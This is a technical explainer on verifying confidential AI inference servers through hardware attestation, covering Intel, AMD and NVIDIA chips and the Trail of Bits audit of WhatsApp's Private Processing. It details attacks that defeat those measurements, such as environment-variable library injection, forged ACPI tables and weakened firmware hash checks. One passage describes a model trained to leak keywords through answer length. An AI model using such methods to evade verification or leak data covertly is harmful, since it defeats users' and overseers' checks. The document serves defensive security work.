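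A signed build record relies on the same chips as the server's own evidence, and Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from their threat model. Someone with a processor key stolen through an attack like TEE.fail could sign a record of a build that never happened. The hospital already relies on those chips, so it takes on little extra risk. A regulator that doubts the chips should prefer a reproducible build, which it can check on its own computers.

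### One inference server, from firmware to weights

To set up a chain of hashes from the firmware to the weights, as Tinfoil does, the builder first makes a small system disk that nobody can change. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes using a cut-down Ubuntu with a stripped kernel. The server mounts the disk as read-only and keeps temporary data in memory, so by default nothing survives a restart. One tool for building the disk is mkosi, which Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* says produces identical disk images from identical inputs and lists every Debian package inside.

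The Linux feature dm-verity can then protect the disk. It arranges the hashes of the disk's blocks in a tree with a single root hash, and checks each block against that root whenever a program reads it. The root hash goes into the kernel's command line, the settings text the kernel receives at startup. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* documents this arrangement for a system of Intel CVMs, and zkSecurity found a similar one in its audit of dstack, another system that uses Intel's TDX.

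The walkthrough below follows Tinfoil's design, with the system disk's hash placed where COCOON puts it.

| Stage | What goes into the hash | Where the hash goes | Who can recompute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | The firmware file | The processor's signed evidence | Anyone with the pinned firmware release |
| Kernel and initial files | The kernel, and a small set of files that includes the first boot program | The processor's signed evidence | Anyone who rebuilds the image |
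| Kernel command line | Its full text, including the hashes of the system disk and the configuration file | The processor's signed evidence | Anyone with the published release |
| System disk | Every block, through the hash tree | The kernel command line | Anyone who rebuilds the image |
| Configuration file | The whole file, which names the containers, the weights and the resources | The kernel command line | Anyone, because the file is public |
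| Containers | Each container image | The configuration file | Anyone who can download the image |
| Weights | Every block, through a second hash tree | The configuration file | Anyone for a public model; otherwise the owner and its chosen reviewers |

The first boot program checks the configuration file against the hash in the command line, then mounts the weights under dm-verity and starts the containers. If the operator changes even one character of the file, the check fails. The operator could update the hash in the command line so that the check passes, but the processor's evidence would then no longer match the published values.

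On AMD processors the first link needs extra work, because the launch measurement omits a kernel that loads later. The usual remedy is to put the kernel's expected hash in the CVM's initial memory, which the measurement covers, and have the firmware check the kernel against that hash. The firmware has to support this check, and NVIDIA FLARE's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building* tells users to build firmware that does.

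Imamura describes another way to fix which containers can run, from the open-source project Confidential Containers. The host puts the hash of a policy file into the signed report, and the CVM launches only the containers that the policy permits. The verifier must check both the policy's hash and the code meant to enforce the policy, because an approved policy has no effect if the code doesn't apply it.

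### What the measurement leaves out

Gloria Z uses the term "measurement completeness" for the requirement that the measurement cover everything that influences the model's behaviour. She considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely failure, because an adversary can exploit one without breaking any cryptography. The measurement might miss flags, environment variables or files that load after boot.

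The best public example is WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a service that runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside TEEs so that Meta can't read the messages. A phone connects to a coordinating CVM on an AMD processor, and that CVM passes the text to other CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs. The app connects only if Cloudflare, an outside company, has signed the CVM's measurement.

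Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the design before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and the machines, and assumed that Meta's own staff might be the attackers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight less serious ones open.

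One high-severity finding concerned a settings file that set environment variables for a program run at startup. Each CVM read its certificates and configuration, including this file, from a disk image supplied by the host, and no measurement covered that image. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library before any others. A Meta engineer could have set it to a malicious library, disguised as a data file on the same disk image, and run code with full privileges inside the CVM. The measurement would still have been correct, so the phone would have sent the user's messages. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

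Another gap was in the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs. Hess and colleagues wrote a table that described a fake device. When the CVM started, its kernel ran the device's setup routine, which wrote a value they had chosen into the CVM's memory without changing the launch measurement. Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash, and that hash is now part of the launch measurement.

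Meta restricted the environment variables and measured the ACPI tables. Measuring an input is safer than restricting it, because a restriction works only if its author has thought of every dangerous value. But each change to a measured input produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve and publish, which is impractical for details such as a machine's network address.

The third finding was that someone at Meta compiled the virtual firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer with access to that storage could have replaced the firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel hashes instead of all 32. Finding a malicious startup file that matches 4 bytes takes about 4.3 billion attempts ($2^{32}$), well within reach of one computer. The altered firmware would pass every normal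 test, and Meta would approve its measurement along with a legitimate update. Meta has since automated its builds and tied the binaries to recorded sources, but its images were still not fully reproducible at the last review, so outsiders can't rule out such a change by reading the source code.

The remaining high-severity findings concerned how Meta's software checked evidence. For example, the phone accepted old evidence and relied on the firmware's own report of its patch level, and the GPU servers did not check NVIDIA's attestation. Meta fixed all of these problems except one, which it partly fixed. A verifier still can't fully establish that an approved chip is untampered and in Meta's custody.

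Tinfoil's configuration file would close the first of these gaps for any setting written in it, because a change to the file changes the measurement. The measured code of Tinfoil's request router likewise contains the list that assigns each model to a code repository, and Tinfoil's other systems can supply only server addresses while the router runs. The one exception is the encrypted disks that customers can attach for their own data, which the measurement doesn't cover. Tinfoil warns that the host could restore an older copy of such a disk.

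A system prompt needs the same treatment, because editing it changes the measurement only if it is part of the measured image or configuration. If a server outside the CVM adds the prompt to each request, the operator can rewrite it without changing the evidence. The reviewer of build H therefore has to check where each input comes from as well as what the code does with it.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture covers files that programs open later. It hashes each file when a program accesses it and extends a protected register with the hash. A verifier can then reject a library version with a known flaw, but it has to check a long list of files and rely on the kernel to log them accurately.

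### Hashing the weights

Software can hash an entire file of any size, but the host controls the disk and could change the file after the check. Tinfoil (2026) sees this weakness in signed model files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one such scheme, in which the publisher signs a manifest of the model's files. The signature shows who published the files, but the server needs a check that still applies when it loads them.

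The hash tree provides one. Take a model of 140 gigabytes, divided into blocks of 4,096 bytes:

1. The tool hashes each of the roughly 34 million blocks, which gives 34 million hashes of 32 bytes.
2. It packs the hashes 128 to a block, since 128 × 32 = 4,096, and hashes those blocks in turn.
3. The number of blocks falls from about 267,000 to about 2,090, then to 17, then to one. The hash of the last block is the root.

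The kernel can check any block of weights using only the four hash blocks between that block and the root. The tree adds about 1/127 of the model's size, or 0.8%, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurement. Packaging the largest model Tinfoil tested, Kimi K2 at 554 gigabytes, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the checks on, but the model answers at full speed once its weights are in the GPU's memory.

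The hash has to cover the weights the server uses, so hashing the original 16-bit weights isn't enough if the program later rounds them to 4 bits. The operator can hash the 4-bit file, or include the rounding program and its settings in the measured software. Even then, an evaluator who tested the 16-bit version has not tested the 4-bit version that the server runs.

The measurement also needs to capture the order of a model's layers. A model with one layer that doubles its input and another that adds 3 turns 5 into 13 if the doubling comes first and 16 if the addition does. If a developer hashes each layer separately and sorts the hashes before combining them, to avoid revealing the model's structure, both orderings produce the same hash. Gloria Z warns against this kind of underspecified sequence.

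Meta's system had a similar flaw. It hashed the contents of a folder's files in filename order but left out the names. Hess and colleagues give the example of one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. An engineer could rename the long prompt's file to something the program ignores and give its old name to the short prompt. If the files' alphabetical order stays the same, the hash doesn't change, but the model now uses the short prompt for long conversations. The auditors recommended hashing a single archive that includes the names. Meta left the issue unresolved, reasoning that such files can't introduce unmeasured code. That is reasonable for privacy, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know which prompt is in use.

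The assumption that weights can't carry code holds only for some file formats. Meta's servers at first loaded weights from Python "pickle" files, which can run code when loaded, so code in a doctored file could have stolen messages. Meta then moved to vLLM, which can't load weights from pickle files, according to the auditors.

A developer can publish the root hash of a secret model without revealing its weights. Customers can then see that the same weights are in use from one day to the next, and an evaluator can name the exact weights it tested. The hash is always 32 bytes long, so it doesn't reveal the model's size either. However, as Imamura notes, a hash conceals only what others can't guess. Nobody will guess billions of weights, but an outsider could discover a short system prompt by hashing likely candidates until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random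 string to the prompt before hashing it.

### Can outsiders audit secret inference code?

Most of these steps are easiest with open software, and the largest companies don't fully publish theirs. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, compared designs from Apple, Google and Anthropic. Apple publishes its server images but only part of the source and build process, and the other two publish neither binaries nor source. Critics can fairly object that customers who rely on a hash of such software must still trust the company they wanted to check. Gloria Z, who favours the technology, leaves open whether anyone can properly judge inference code they can see only in part.

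A provider can let auditors in under a confidentiality agreement, as Meta does for its weights and prompts. A second firm, NCC Group (2025), also reviewed Meta's system. The findings above show how much such auditors can catch. But an audit covers the code as it stood at the time, and every later build has a new hash. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to have an outside reviewer examine and publicly vouch for the changes whenever it can't release an image promptly, but the hospital still has to trust a firm that the provider pays.

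Imamura proposes moving the review into a TEE, so that no person sees the code. One program in the TEE compiles the secret source and issues a signed record that links the source's hash to the binary's hash. Another runs automated checks on the source and signs the results together with the source's hash. The verifier checks that the two records match each other and the server's evidence. Both programs must be open to inspection, because otherwise the verifier has to trust whoever wrote them.

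The prototype ran Bandit, a scanner that looks for security flaws in Python code. Such a scan establishes less than a reviewer who reads build H and concludes that nothing stores a prompt. A developer could also run many checks and show only the favorable results, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify the checks they require.

The same approach works for testing a model whose weights are secret. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, used its tools to examine the internal activity of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside a TEE with eight GPUs. Confidential computing slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use, mainly because the tools required many more encrypted exchanges between the processor and the GPUs. That slowdown is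 acceptable for an occasional audit.

A company can also publish only the parts of its code that enforce its promises. Tinfoil, for example, keeps its closed-source billing system outside the CVM and publishes the code that decides which usage records leave. A company with a secret inference program could enclose it in open code that controls the network and disk and sends every request through the filter. This may be enough for the regulator's claim about safeguards, but not for a customer who wants proof of which model is answering, because the secret program could load the approved weights and then ignore them.

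It also does not fully settle the privacy claim. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give unusually long answers whenever a message contains certain keywords. Encryption hides the words of the answer but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell which messages contained the keywords. Padding answers to standard lengths would make this harder. Meta agreed that the leak exists but judged its impact low and did not close it.

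## Producing evidence from Intel and AMD processors

The chain of hashes that leads to build H starts in the processor, which measures the CVM's first code and signs the result. Intel and AMD processors measure different amounts, sign with different kinds of keys and rely on different supporting files, so a verifier needs separate code for each.

### Intel TDX: a launch measurement and four registers

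Intel calls a CVM a trust domain. The hypervisor can manage one only through the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. According to *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* in the Linux kernel documentation, the module runs in a special processor mode and its own isolated range of memory.

To create a trust domain, the hypervisor gives the module the first pages of memory, which hold the virtual firmware and its initial settings. The module hashes these pages as it adds them. The final hash is the launch measurement, a 48-byte value called MRTD, which cannot change once the CVM is running.

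Later measurements go into four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential computing in public clouds, describes the usual layout. RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the kernel, and RTMR2 the kernel's command line and initial files. RTMR3 is free for applications and anything else that loads after boot.

This layout is only a convention. In the manual for its attestation libraries, Intel (2023) tells verifiers to ask the firmware vendor what RTMR0 and RTMR1 contain, the operating system vendor about RTMR2, and the workload owner about RTMR3.

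Separate registers help locate a change. If the operator replaces the kernel, RTMR1 changes but MRTD stays the same. However, the virtual firmware fills RTMR1, so modified firmware could start a malicious kernel and record the hash of the approved one. A verifier that knows which MRTD value to expect would detect the modified firmware.

The evidence also includes a hash of the TDX module (MRSEAM), a hash that identifies the module's signer (MRSIGNERSEAM) and the module's security version number, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. Other fields show whether debug mode is on, and three 48-byte fields let whoever creates the CVM attach identifiers of the owner or the configuration. Software in the CVM can also supply 64 bytes of data, enough for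 a 32-byte nonce and the 32-byte hash of a public key.

### From a local report to a signed quote

The TDX module can only put these values in a local report, which the processor protects with a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed and checked with the same secret key. That key never leaves the processor, so only software on the same machine, and not the hospital, can check the report.

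The conversion relies on SGX, whose protected programs Intel calls enclaves. Intel describes the sequence:

1. A program in the CVM passes its 64 bytes to the TDX module and asks for a report.
2. The module collects the CVM's measurements, and the processor adds the module's own measurement and the MAC.
3. The CVM sends the report to the quoting enclave, an SGX program that runs outside the CVM, usually on the host.
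4. The quoting enclave has the processor check the MAC, then signs the report with its attestation key. The signed version is called a quote.

The host carries messages between the CVM and the enclave. It can block them, but if it changes the report, the MAC no longer matches.

The hospital also needs a reason to trust the attestation key, because the quoting enclave generated that key itself. During setup, another Intel enclave checks that the quoting enclave is on the same machine and certifies the public attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK). The processor derives the PCK from its own secrets and its firmware version, and Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. A verifier can then follow the chain from Intel's root certificate to the PCK certificate, the attestation key, and finally the quote.

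This design makes TDX depend on SGX, because anyone who can read the quoting enclave's memory can steal the attestation key, however well TDX protects the CVMs. Intel may be preparing to have the TDX module supply quotes instead. Its reference table *td scope metadata*, from April 2026, has a field for the maximum size of a quote "received from TDX Module".

A verifier can't judge a quote without further files, which Intel supplies through its provisioning certification service:

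- **PCK certificate.** It belongs to one processor or platform at one firmware level. The server's operator normally stores a copy, and the quote includes it.
- **Revocation lists.** They name the certificates that Intel has withdrawn.
- **TCB information.** For each processor family, this file shows which firmware versions are up to date and which are not, and can point to the relevant security advisories.
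- **Quoting enclave identity.** This contains the expected measurement of the enclave that signed the quote.

Intel's *infrastructure setup* guide tells operators to run a caching service for these files, either on each machine or centrally. Intel signs the files, so whoever runs the cache can't forge them but can keep serving an old revocation list. Intel's verification library uses the files to check that the quote is genuine and the firmware is current. The verifier must compare MRTD and the four registers with their expected values itself.

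### AMD SEV-SNP: one measurement, fixed at launch

AMD assigns all of this work to the AMD Secure Processor, a separate core on the same chip with its own firmware. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes three launch commands, which the hypervisor uses to start the launch, add pages of memory, and finish the launch. The secure processor hashes what the hypervisor adds and stores the final 48-byte value as the launch measurement. The hypervisor can run the CVM only after that.

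According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the launch measurement leaves out one page, a table from the host that tells the CVM which features the processor has. The secure processor only checks that the table's values are safe.

During launch, the CVM receives keys for an encrypted channel to the secure processor, and it can use this channel to request an attestation report at any time. The hypervisor carries the messages but can't read them or change them unnoticed. In *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, Christer and Rezabek contrast the single component an AMD CVM deals with to Intel TDX, which needs a module, a processor instruction and an enclave.

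The report is 1,184 bytes long. Besides the launch measurement, it contains 64 bytes from the CVM, a 64-byte chip identifier, the policy that determines whether debugging is allowed, and 32 bytes that the host sets at launch.

It also contains four sets of firmware versions, because AMD lets a host replace the secure processor's firmware while CVMs are running. The first set gives the versions in use now, and the second gives those in use when the CVM started. A verifier that reads only the current set could miss that the CVM started under firmware with a known flaw. The third set gives the versions that the host has committed to and can no longer undo. The fourth gives the versions for which the secure processor derived its signing key.

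A customer can also sign the launch measurement it expects. If the host passes this signed statement, called an identity block, to the secure processor, the processor finishes the launch only if the measurement matches. The report then includes a hash of the customer's public key, so a verifier can recognise the customer's CVMs by that key. But cloud providers often don't offer this option.

### A different key for each firmware version

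The secure processor normally signs with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from the firmware versions. Updating the firmware therefore changes the key. The chip can also derive the keys for older firmware versions, but not for newer ones.

A chain of hashes can provide this one-way property. Suppose the chip has a secret $S$ and there are three firmware versions:

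$$k_3 = H(S), \qquad k_2 = H(k_3), \qquad k_1 = H(k_2)$$

Firmware version 2 receives only $k_2$. It can hash $k_2$ to get $k_1$, but it would have to reverse the hash to get $k_3$. If a flaw in version 2 leaks its key, the attacker can't pass as version 3, and a verifier that requires version 3 rejects the forgeries. This protection fails if the attacker extracts $S$ itself. Intel's PCK has a similar property, since a valid signature shows that the firmware is at least as recent as the certificate states.

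After an update, the host can set the secure processor to keep signing with an older version's key for a while, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificate. The reported version can therefore be lower than the installed one, but never higher.

AMD offers cloud companies an alternative, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK). AMD's key service derives the key from a seed that belongs to one cloud company and sends the encrypted key to each machine. The key's certificate names the cloud company instead of a chip, according to *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024).

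The VLEK makes it easier to move work between machines, but a leaked key does more damage. Since the seed belongs to the whole company, machines with the same firmware versions share a key. Someone who extracts it from one machine could sign for all of them and fill in any chip identifier. A verifier that rejects the stolen key also rejects every uncompromised machine still using it.

AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, the AMD SEV key, which certifies the VCEK or VLEK. A verifier can download these certificates from AMD's key service.

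| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Signed evidence | Quote | Attestation report |
| Launch measurement | MRTD, 48 bytes | One value, 48 bytes |
| Runtime registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 48 bytes each | None |
| Data from software in the CVM | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Data set at creation | Three fields of 48 bytes | 32 bytes from the host, and a hash of the owner's key if the host passes on an identity block |
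| Debug setting | In the CVM's attributes | In the CVM's policy |
| Low-level firmware | A hash and version number for the TDX module; version numbers for most of the rest | Version numbers only |
| Chip identity | Through the PCK certificate | In the report and the VCEK certificate; a VLEK certificate names the cloud company |
| Signer | Quoting enclave | AMD Secure Processor |
| Signature | ECDSA with a 256-bit key | ECDSA with a 384-bit key |
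| Certificate chain | Intel root, Intel intermediate, PCK, attestation key | AMD root, AMD SEV key, VCEK or VLEK |
| Collateral | PCK certificate, revocation lists, TCB information, quoting enclave identity | Certificates from AMD's key service; the verifier sets its own minimum versions, for example from AMD's security bulletins |

### Version numbers in place of hashes

An AMD report might list security version numbers of 9 for the boot loader, 0 for the security operating system, 23 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 72 for the microcode. A verifier can use these numbers to reject firmware with a known flaw, but it can't use them to check what the firmware does. The report contains no hash of the firmware, so even an outsider who had the complete source code of version 23 and could compile it exactly would have nothing to compare the result with.

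Different builds of a component can also share a security version number, because Intel raises the number only when an update matters for security.

The secure processor runs only firmware that AMD has signed, so assurance about this layer comes from AMD's signature. If a government forced AMD to sign a build with a hidden weakness and the usual version number, no verifier could distinguish a server running that build from one running the normal firmware, because both would produce the same report.

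Intel is more open here because the quote contains hashes of the TDX module and the quoting enclave, so a verifier can at least tell when either program changes. Microcode and several supporting components still appear only as version numbers.

### Making up for the missing registers

In a typical cloud setup, AMD's launch measurement covers just the virtual firmware, and AMD has no registers to record what loads later.

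The usual remedy is to put hashes of the kernel, its initial files and its command line into the launch image for the firmware to check. AMD's guide *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* notes that this works only with OVMF, a family of open-source firmware. The method adds little code, but it combines everything into a single launch measurement. If the operator updates the kernel, that measurement changes, and the verifier can't tell from the report which part is different. Someone also has to publish a new reference value for every update.

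A virtual TPM, a program that imitates a TPM chip, gives the CVM a set of registers that the firmware and kernel can extend during an ordinary boot. Operating systems can already use one, and the verifier can see each boot step in the event log.

If the host runs a virtual TPM, it can make the TPM report anything, so the customer still has to trust the provider. Running the virtual TPM inside an AMD CVM is safer, because the CVM can divide its own memory into four privilege levels. Eisoldt and colleagues describe a virtual TPM that runs at the most privileged level, where the customer's own operating system can't tamper with it.

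The verifier then needs a link between the virtual TPM and the chip. The virtual TPM has its own signing key, so the software puts a hash of the public key into the 64-byte data field of the AMD report. A verifier checks AMD's signature on the report, finds the hash, and uses the matching key to check the TPM's signed registers. The launch measurement must also cover the virtual TPM's code, because otherwise a program that invents register values could put a hash of its own key in the report.

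Storage is another weakness of virtual TPMs. A physical TPM keeps its permanent data inside the chip, but a virtual one usually keeps it in a file on the host. Eisoldt and colleagues point out that encrypting this file hides its contents but doesn't by itself stop the host from damaging it or restoring an old copy.

A virtual TPM is less necessary with Intel's TDX than with AMD's chips, because TDX has runtime registers. But the first two of those registers depend on the virtual firmware, as does AMD's launch-image method. With either company's chips, an outsider who can't check the virtual firmware can't rely on the measurements of software loaded after it.

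### Who supplies the virtual firmware

Each big public cloud company puts its own virtual firmware into customers' virtual machines, according to Glaze's *Move fast, make shit* (2025), a blog post about the state of attestation. The exception is a customer who rents a whole physical server and runs the hypervisor too.

If the provider keeps that firmware secret, a verifier can compare the launch measurement only with the provider's reference value, which proves very little when the provider's honesty is in question.

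Eisoldt and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice on the three largest clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which by their figures had 31%, 20% and 12% of the market. They assumed that the cloud provider was hostile and the chip maker honest, and they left out side-channel attacks. For each service, they looked at how a customer can tell its own CVM from another, what the measurements cover, whether anyone can reproduce them, and which companies the customer has to trust.

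The results describe the services as they were around February 2025. The study left out Azure's TDX machines, which were still in preview, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon both runs the cloud and makes the protection.

| Service | Can the CVM get evidence straight from the hardware? | Can outsiders rebuild the measured firmware? | Where the customer still has to trust the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
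| Azure CVM on AMD | No | No | A closed layer inside the CVM, which includes the virtual TPM |
| Azure containers on AMD | Yes | No | The closed system that enforces the customer's container policy |
| AWS CVM on AMD | Yes | Yes | The operating system image, which AWS modifies and the hardware doesn't measure |
| Google CVM on AMD | Yes | No | The firmware, and any measurement of later stages |
| Google CVM on Intel | Yes | No | The firmware that fills the first runtime registers |

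Azure intervened the most, placing a layer of Microsoft software between the customer's operating system and the hardware in its CVMs. That layer requested one AMD report during startup and stored it in the virtual TPM, where the customer could read it. The customer couldn't add a nonce to the AMD report, so the hospital would have received a genuine report with no proof of its age. Fresh signatures had to come from the virtual TPM, whose code was secret and whose key Azure had certified. Azure also offered a service in an SGX enclave that checked the evidence for the customer, but outsiders could compare that enclave's measurement only with a value from Azure.

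Azure's container service gave direct access to AMD's reports, which included a hash of the customer's policy on containers, commands and environment variables. But outsiders couldn't check the software that had to enforce the policy, because it was Microsoft's closed-source code.

AWS had the most open firmware. Anyone could compile its published source and recompute the launch measurement, but the measurement covered only the firmware. Two customers with the same firmware could therefore show the same measurement while running entirely different systems. An attacker could answer the hospital from their own CVM, and the measurement would match. An AWS tool also modified each customer's operating system image before launch, and customers couldn't export the modified copy to inspect it.

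Google's Intel service was the only one of the five in which the measurements could identify a particular customer's system, because TDX's runtime registers cover the kernel and what loads after it. But Google's closed-source firmware recorded the early measurements, so a customer had to trust Google before trusting the registers. Eisoldt and colleagues' finding on Google's AMD service is weaker than the rest, because they found no documentation of where Google's virtual TPM runs and assumed that it was outside the CVM.

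The study concluded that customers of every service still had to trust the provider, so using the services was, strictly speaking, superfluous. The way the services were built supports the finding about trust well, but calling them superfluous goes too far. The study shows that a provider could put hostile code into its firmware, which a curious administrator with access to one host could not do alone. A CVM still blocks that administrator and an intruder who takes over the hypervisor. This is a real gain over a contract for the hospital, but a customer who suspects the cloud company itself gains much less.

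### The providers' case, and the cost of choice

Glaze mainly argues that customers pay a cloud company to do the maintenance. Virtual firmware has to fit the provider's hypervisor closely, and outsiders can't easily debug it because they can't see how that hypervisor works. Azure once let customers bring their own firmware in a private preview, and ended it because, by Glaze's account, too few wanted the work. Eisoldt and colleagues accept some of this, and add that companies pooling data for a joint project often worry more about each other than about the cloud.

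Providers can't always publish the source code for the firmware they are running, because they learn of some flaws under embargo, an agreement to keep the details secret until a fix is ready. A customer who recompiles the source also has to trust the compiler. Google builds with its own recent version, and Glaze argues that using an older public one could produce worse firmware.

Glaze also doubts that anyone can avoid trusting the host, since the provider could send a chosen customer to a machine whose secrets it had extracted. Glaze thinks providers have no business reason to attack their customers and that the realistic danger is a government order. Eisoldt and colleagues raise the same danger and cite the US CLOUD Act, which can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad.

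Glaze suggests making such an order hard to carry out in secret. A provider could publish its signed firmware a couple of weeks before using it, so that researchers could look for unexplained changes, and also publish the source unless an embargo prevents it. This takes much less effort than letting every customer choose. It would also help the hospital more than a secret reference value does, because a hostile version would have to be published before it was used.

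Customer-supplied firmware would give stronger protection, since customers could refuse to release secrets to any machine whose measurement they hadn't computed themselves. A specialist such as Red Hat could sell the firmware to customers who don't want to write their own. Glaze estimates that the option would cost a provider at least $20 million to build and at least $1 million a year to maintain. This is one engineer's judgement, without a breakdown, but even several times that amount would be small beside the billions that a leading developer invests in its weights. Low customer demand seems a bigger obstacle than the price.

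The offers have changed since the study. By July 2026, Kostal and colleagues were describing Azure machines that combine TDX with NVIDIA GPUs. Their draft format for attestation results includes MRTD, all four runtime registers and the CVM's 64 bytes, so a customer could compare these values with its own. Receiving MRTD doesn't help an outsider who lacks the source code to recompute it. Much of the information about the operating system, such as whether secure boot and kernel debugging are on, still comes from a TPM, and one field records whether the CVM meets a standard that Microsoft defines.

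An AI company can keep a cloud company's secret code out of the CVM today by renting whole servers and supplying open firmware itself. The hospital could then recompute the launch measurement from the public source code. The AI company would have to maintain the firmware, and whoever owns the building would still have the physical access that an attack like TEE.fail requires.

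## Producing evidence from NVIDIA GPUs

Even if the hospital can recompute every processor measurement from the virtual firmware up to build H, those measurements don't cover the GPU, which runs the model with its own memory and firmware.

A CVM can encrypt data before passing it to a disk or a network card, because those devices only store or carry it. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so the weights and the doctors' prompts must be unencrypted in its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hostile host that can install different firmware on the GPU, move it from one CVM to another, or take it out of the server and put it back. If the approved software in the CVM sent prompts to a compromised GPU, the processor's evidence would still match.

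NVIDIA introduced its protection in 2023 with the Hopper generation of GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and continued it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). Each GPU gets a protected region of memory, an encrypted channel to the CVM and its own attestation key. For this protection to work, the software that controls the GPU has to run in a CVM on an Intel or AMD processor.

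### From fixed code to running firmware

Besides the cores that do the model's arithmetic, the H100 contains small processors that start and guard it. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU, and a third processor, SEC2, checks and decrypts incoming data. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the startup sequence:

1. The FSP's boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture, checks the FSP's firmware. On boards that have one, a separate security chip made by Microchip checks it too.
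2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the CVM, places two firmware images for the GSP in ordinary shared memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, along with its hash and signature.
3. The FSP copies the first image, checks the signature and lets the image run.
4. The first image copies the second into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it. The second image then manages the GPU.

NVIDIA usually ships the two GSP images with the driver. If the driver is on the measured system disk, as it would be in the hospital's server, the processor's evidence already commits to both images. But that evidence doesn't cover the VBIOS (the startup firmware stored on the GPU board), and it can't show that the chip receiving the images is genuine.

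These checks are the GPU's version of secure boot, so an outsider still needs a signed report.

### A key that depends on the firmware

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret into the chip's fuses. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware at startup to derive its attestation key. In simplified form:

$$k = F(S \,\|\, m)$$

Here $S$ is the fused secret, $m$ is the firmware measurement, and $F$ is a one-way function that turns them into a key $k$. If one byte of the measured firmware changes, $m$ and $k$ change too. The GPU then uses a permanent device identity key to sign a certificate for the new attestation key. The certificate includes a firmware identifier, and the verifier compares this identifier with the report.

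Two different NVIDIA firmware builds should produce different signing keys. AMD's processors derive their signing keys from firmware version numbers, so two builds with the same version numbers produce the same key on a given chip.

### Agreeing on a secret through an untrusted host

The driver and the GPU communicate through memory and wiring that the host controls, so they need encryption keys that the host doesn't know. They set up the keys with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the Distributed Management Task Force, an industry body. SPDM defines messages that let a device prove its identity, open an encrypted session and deliver signed measurements.

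The session starts with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which Nertney and Mandakolathur include in their outline of the startup process. It lets two parties agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper reads every message. In an example with small numbers, both sides know 5 and 23.

| Step | Driver | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a secret number | 6 | 15 |
| Raise 5 to that power, divide by 23 and send the remainder | 8 | 19 |
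| Raise the number received to the secret power, divide by 23 and keep the remainder | 2 | 2 |

Both now hold the number 2. The host has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, and with such small numbers it could find the secrets by trial and error. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to find them on today's computers.

A fake GPU could also do the arithmetic in the exchange, so a GPU's certificates and signed report have to establish that the GPU is genuine.

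On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret: six for messages to and from the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the engines that copy data in bulk. To send data, the CVM encrypts it with one of these keys and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Both sides also count the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host sends again.

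### Five certificates and 64 measurements

A verifier program, often in the same CVM, starts the check by sending the GPU a nonce, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe in *ENCLAVEX*. The GPU puts the nonce in a report and signs the report with its attestation key. The verifier then needs five certificates to connect that key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
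|---|---|---|
| Attestation certificate, for the key that signs reports | This GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity certificate, for this GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner certificate | NVIDIA's model key | The driver |
| Model certificate | NVIDIA's root key | The driver |
| Root certificate | NVIDIA's root key | The verifier's own copy |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a complete chain of false certificates beneath it.

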